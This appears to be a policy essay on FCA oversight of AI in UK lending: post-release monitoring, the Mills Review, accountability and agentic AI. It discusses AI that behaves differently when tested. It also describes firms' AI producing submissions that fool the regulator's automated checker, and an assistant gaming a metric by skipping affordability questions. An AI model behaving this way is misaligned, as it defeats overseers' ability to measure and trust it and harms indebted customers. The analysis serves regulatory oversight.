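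When an AI system behaves differently where it is measured, finding the cause is harder than it was with Volkswagen. People had written the software that recognised the emissions test, so someone could explain which inputs it used. A language model learns its responses in training, and its developer may have no list of the cues it reacts to. Asking the assistant whether it knew about the test is inconclusive, because training has shaped that answer too. Inspectors also can't rely on the assistant to tip them off as a nurse might, although the people who build it and work alongside it can do so.

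Outsiders also have less access to the lender's assistant than to a car. The West Virginia researchers could attach their equipment to a car and drive it without Volkswagen's help, but only borrowers who have missed a payment can use the assistant. To test it independently, the FCA would need lenders to create realistic loan accounts for its testers, without telling the teams that build and run the assistant which accounts they are.

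## Monitoring outcomes after release and deciding who answers for them

Even if the lender's missed-payments assistant passes every test before release, nobody knows how well it will work a year later. Its customers will change, its supplier will update the model, and other companies' AI systems will start interacting with it.

### What release tests cannot settle

Some results arrive after the system that produced them has been replaced. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. If the lender updates its assistant every two months, the six-month results for one version arrive when its third successor is already in use. By then the results are mainly useful for checking whether the faster indicators predicted them.

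A change in customers can look like a change in the assistant. Suppose repayment arrangements last six months for 80% of customers who forgot a payment and 50% of those who lost a job. If 10% of customers have lost their jobs, the overall rate is 77%. If a large local employer closes and that share rises to 40%, the overall rate falls to 68%, even though the assistant is as good as before. The lender should therefore compare results within each group. Otherwise it might look for a fault in the assistant when only the customers have changed, or blame the economy when the assistant is at fault.

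Mills warns that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see only marginal signals. Suppose 20 lenders use the same model in their assistants, and each has 200 customers a month who disclose a crisis. After an update, the assistants fail to hand over 8% of these customers to staff, up from 5%. If each lender sets an alarm at three standard deviations above its usual 10 misses a month, 20 misses will trigger it. At the new rate, a lender has less than a one in five chance of reaching 20 in a given month. Three or four of the lenders would probably get an alarm, and each might attribute it to its own customers. Across all 20 lenders, monthly misses would rise from about 200 to 320, far above a combined alarm threshold of about 241. But someone would have to collect the figures from every lender, and the lenders would have to count misses in the same way.

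Firms' systems can also cause harm in combination, even when each works as intended. Suppose a customer has £150 a month to spare and asks a personal AI agent (a system that can take actions for her) to deal with her debts. The agent agrees to pay the lender £100 a month and a credit card company £90. Each firm's software compares its own payment with £150 and approves it, but together the payments are £40 more than she can spare. The lender's release tests would miss this unless they included customers negotiating with another firm at the same time.

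### From a warning to a proven remedy

The Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor outcomes and act on the causes of poor ones. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes from the Mills Review that checking an AI system when it goes live is no longer enough and firms need to track drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to document their monitoring and how they fixed any problems, as evidence for the FCA.

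For the lender, an early indicator is the share of customers who stop replying when the assistant asks about their income. This share is usually 8%, but in October it is 12% of 5,000 conversations. The lender opens an inquiry because the share is above the control limit of about 9.2%, set three standard deviations above the usual rate. It should have decided beforehand who runs the inquiry and who can switch the assistant off, because staff can easily ignore an alarm that only sends an email.

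The inquiry splits the figures by date, version and type of customer. The rise affects every type of customer and began on 3 October, when the supplier updated the model. Debt specialists read 50 of the abandoned conversations and find that the assistant now asks for all of a customer's income and spending in one long message, whereas the previous version asked for one item at a time.

The lender changes the assistant's instructions, but it also has to help the customers who have already stopped replying. There were 600 in October, about 200 more than usual. The lender can't tell which of them would have stopped anyway, so it should contact all 600 and consider refunding any charges they have incurred since.

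A better figure in November wouldn't prove that the correction worked. A month that sets off an alarm is often unusually bad partly by chance, so the next month tends to be better whatever anyone does. The lender could get stronger evidence by randomly giving half of 2,500 customers the corrected version for two weeks and the rest the uncorrected one. If 8.4% of the first group and 12% of the second leave, the difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 6.0. If the fault could seriously hurt someone, the lender should instead go back to the old version for everyone and test the correction on stored conversations.

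The lender also needs to check other indicators besides the one that revealed the problem. The assistant could keep more customers talking by never asking about their income, but then offer them payments they can't afford.

Finally, the lender revises its threshold. Because it checked the figures monthly, the fault ran for four weeks. With weekly checks of 1,250 conversations, the limit would be about 10.3%, and a rate of 12% would very probably have crossed it in the first week. The lender should leave October out when it recalculates the usual rate, or the fault will gradually raise the rate it considers normal.

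### The dispute over AI-specific rules

The FCA has no separate rules for AI and applies its existing ones. It calls itself a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*). In December 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025).

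Early in 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The article reports that firms welcomed the absence of AI-specific regulation but struggled to work out how the existing rules applied to new and untested uses. Respondents similarly told Mills that they wanted clearer interpretation of the rules, and did not ask for them to be replaced.

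Consumers also worry about what happens when something goes wrong. The FCA commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 people for the Mills Review and reports that 20% would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), 68% were concerned about misuse of personal and financial data, and 67% about a lack of protection if something went wrong. Such protection was the most common factor in whether people would adopt these services, at 32%. Guidance that only helps firms to comply would not address much of this concern.

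Rathi's argument is strong against rules that prescribe a technology or a way of testing it, since they could be out of date within a year, but much weaker against rules that set minimum results. A rule such as "a customer who discloses a crisis reaches a person within 15 minutes" would have made sense for a call centre and will still make sense after ten more model releases. A better reason for the FCA not to set such a minimum is that it doesn't yet have the evidence to choose the number.

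The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, describes good and poor practice found through supervision, talks with firms and the FCA's own testing schemes. According to LawFuel, the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running). The FCA also saw a risk that firms would depend too heavily on their suppliers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). At the end of November, the FCA described good and poor practice for AI agents and said that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

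The FCA can change examples quickly, which partly answers the worry about rules going out of date. It updated the October page on 1 December, six weeks after publishing it. But a firm can't tell from an example of good practice whether something slightly worse would be a breach. Enforcement may settle some of these questions, as it did in the Citigroup case, by penalising firms that guessed wrong. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected in the use of AI at more than 200 companies. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone read the examples as a reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls.

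Some firms can get more specific help through AI Live Testing, in which they test their use of AI with the FCA. The law firm Freshfields (2025) reports that the FCA received 67 responses to its proposal, most of them strongly supportive. Respondents thought the scheme would help firms put principles into practice and reduce the uncertainty that often stalls AI projects. Applications for the first group closed on 15 September 2025, and the FCA expected to start work with those firms in October.

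The scheme revives the continuing conversation between regulator and firm that the FSA's principles depended on. Firms outside the scheme get some of the benefit, because the October examples draw on it. But the examples can't show whether the scheme helps customers. That would require comparing customers of participating firms with customers of similar firms that applied but didn't get a place, because firms that volunteer to test their AI with a regulator are probably already more careful than average.

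### Where the Duty comes under strain

Mills concludes that the existing framework is sound and makes seven recommendations for adapting it. As an FCA executive director who helped to build the Consumer Duty, Mills had some stake in that conclusion, so the review's account of where the framework will struggle is perhaps more informative. It ranks uses of AI by how much the person still does:

1. The person uses AI as a tool.
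2. The person and the AI plan and act together.
3. The AI recommends and the person decides.
4. The AI prepares an action and the person authorises it.
5. The AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors it.

The table shows the level at which Mills expects each part of the framework to become harder to apply and the level at which it reaches what the review calls a pressure point. These levels are Mills's judgements, based on 140 written submissions and many meetings.

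| Part of the framework | Harder to apply from | Pressure point |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| The perimeter (which activities need FCA authorisation) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| The line between regulated advice and general guidance | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Senior managers' personal accountability | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Consumer Duty | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The lender's assistant is already near the top of this scale. It is at level 4 for the customer, who authorises each arrangement, and at level 5 for the lender's staff, who only monitor it as it makes offers within set limits.

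Mills points out that an AI system at level 5 may make thousands of small decisions. A customer's one-time consent may not be enough, and harm may occur before she notices. Suppose she tells an agent in January to keep her savings in the best-paying account, and in June it moves them to one that charges for early withdrawal. The lender's quiz, given two days after an agreement, has no equivalent here because there is no single moment of agreement to ask about. A firm could instead ask a random sample of customers each month what their agent may do, what it may not do and how to stop it.

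The review recommends standards for mandates, which are records of what an agent may do, the limits it must work within, and how the customer can withdraw permission. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's guidance for consumers describes several ways of giving permission, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent work within limits set in advance. Approving each transaction gives the customer more control at first, but a customer who gets 30 requests a week may soon approve them without reading them.

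### When the supervisor is automated too

Mills also recommends that the FCA use AI agents in its own supervision. The agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and look for patterns across firms. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene, so the FCA's own AI would stop at level 4. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that reporting would move from periodic returns to a continuous flow of data.

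The FCA has adopted at least part of this plan. Its chief data, information and intelligence officer gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), on the day the FCA published the October examples. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervisory work and intervenes sooner.

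Automated supervision could solve the problem of the 20 lenders whose shared model got worse, because the FCA could add up their figures as they arrived. Continuous data would also make it harder for firms to improve only while someone is measuring, as some English hospitals did under the four-hour target.

Firms will use AI to write their submissions, and their systems will learn what the FCA's software accepts. Suppose that software wrongly accepts 5% of the reports that a human supervisor would reject. If a firm's system writes 50 versions of an inadequate report, and the software's errors are independent, the software has a 92% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). A firm that used a similar model to score the drafts could often find that version. This could happen without anyone at the firm intending to deceive, because staff might simply ask for the draft most likely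 to satisfy the regulator. The result would be much like training an assistant against a weak judge.

This is an inference from experiments on training, and supervision may turn out differently because a regulator can investigate and punish a firm, whereas a judge model can only give a low score. Still, the FCA can take some simple precautions, such as asking for records of conversations and payments instead of written descriptions of them, limiting how often a firm may resubmit, and not telling firms which model reads their reports. People should also read a random sample of the submissions that the software clears, because supervisors who decide only the cases referred to them will never see the rest. Mystery shopping and skilled-person reviews would remain useful because they provide evidence that neither the firm's software nor the regulator's has produced.

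Mills mentions the opposite danger, that firms may avoid reasonable risks if the FCA's software reacts to every small deviation. The lender could respond by having its assistant hand every difficult customer to staff, who would then take longer to reach those in crisis.

### Who answers for a bad outcome

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system, whether the firm built or bought it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks this creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

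| Party | What it answers for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that deploys the system | Its own obligations under the Duty, including when it uses a supplier's model | It can't fully inspect the model or control updates |
| Senior manager | Taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Showing real control over a system that acts continuously |
| Model provider | Its contract with the firm, and regulatory duties if it carries out regulated activities | It is often outside the perimeter |
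| Customer's own agent | Nothing, because AI has no legal personality | Someone else has to bear the loss, and who that is may be unclear |

Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms make named people responsible for parts of the business, and the FCA can hold those people to account. Mills thinks personal accountability could discourage firms from treating fines as a cost of growing quickly. At the lender, evidence that the responsible manager took reasonable steps might include a record that they approved the thresholds, read the monitoring reports and had the power to stop the assistant. A manager who first heard about the October fault in the annual board report would have a weaker case. Firms asked Mills for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, particularly for systems that act without approval.

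The consultancy Jaywing objects that lenders are liable for AI they can't fully audit or control, while the FCA's powers don't reach the companies that train the models. The objection is partly fair, especially for a small lender that can't negotiate with a large supplier. But the lender chose to use the model with people in debt, and it can insist on notice of updates or choose another supplier. Dividing the responsibility would also let each company blame the other and leave the customer to work out which was at fault.

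The Treasury can already bring suppliers under direct oversight by designating them as critical third parties, but only if their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A supplier whose model misses a few more customers in crisis at 20 lenders would probably not qualify. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government to extend the power beyond systemic problems.

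Firms face harder questions when customers use their own AI agents. According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability this could create.

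Suppose a customer limits her agent to £100 a month, but it agrees to pay the lender £130. If the lender could have checked the limit and didn't, it would struggle to argue that it had avoided foreseeable harm. If the agent gave the lender a false limit, the fault lies more with the company that supplied the agent. If the customer set the limit at £130 by mistake, she may have to bear some of the loss, though the lender should still have checked that she could afford it. Settling any of these cases requires a record of what she authorised and what the agent told the lender. A&O Shearman notes the review's prediction that a firm unable to allocate liability clearly will probably ask the customer to confirm every step in person, which removes most of the benefit of using an agent.

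Parliament sets the regulatory perimeter, which depends on what a company does. Albu reports the FCA's warning that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Business Quarter explains that a product can also come within the perimeter as it gains functions. For example, an app that starts by displaying loan rates may later apply for loans for its users.

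General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case. About 26% of people in the Mills research trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that formal routes to compensation would not apply. If the lender's assistant tells a customer to accept a payment she can't afford, the Duty covers that advice, but it may not apply if a chatbot tells her the same thing about the same offer. General consumer law offers a remedy only in some of those cases. Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months of July 2026, and then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave it where it is.
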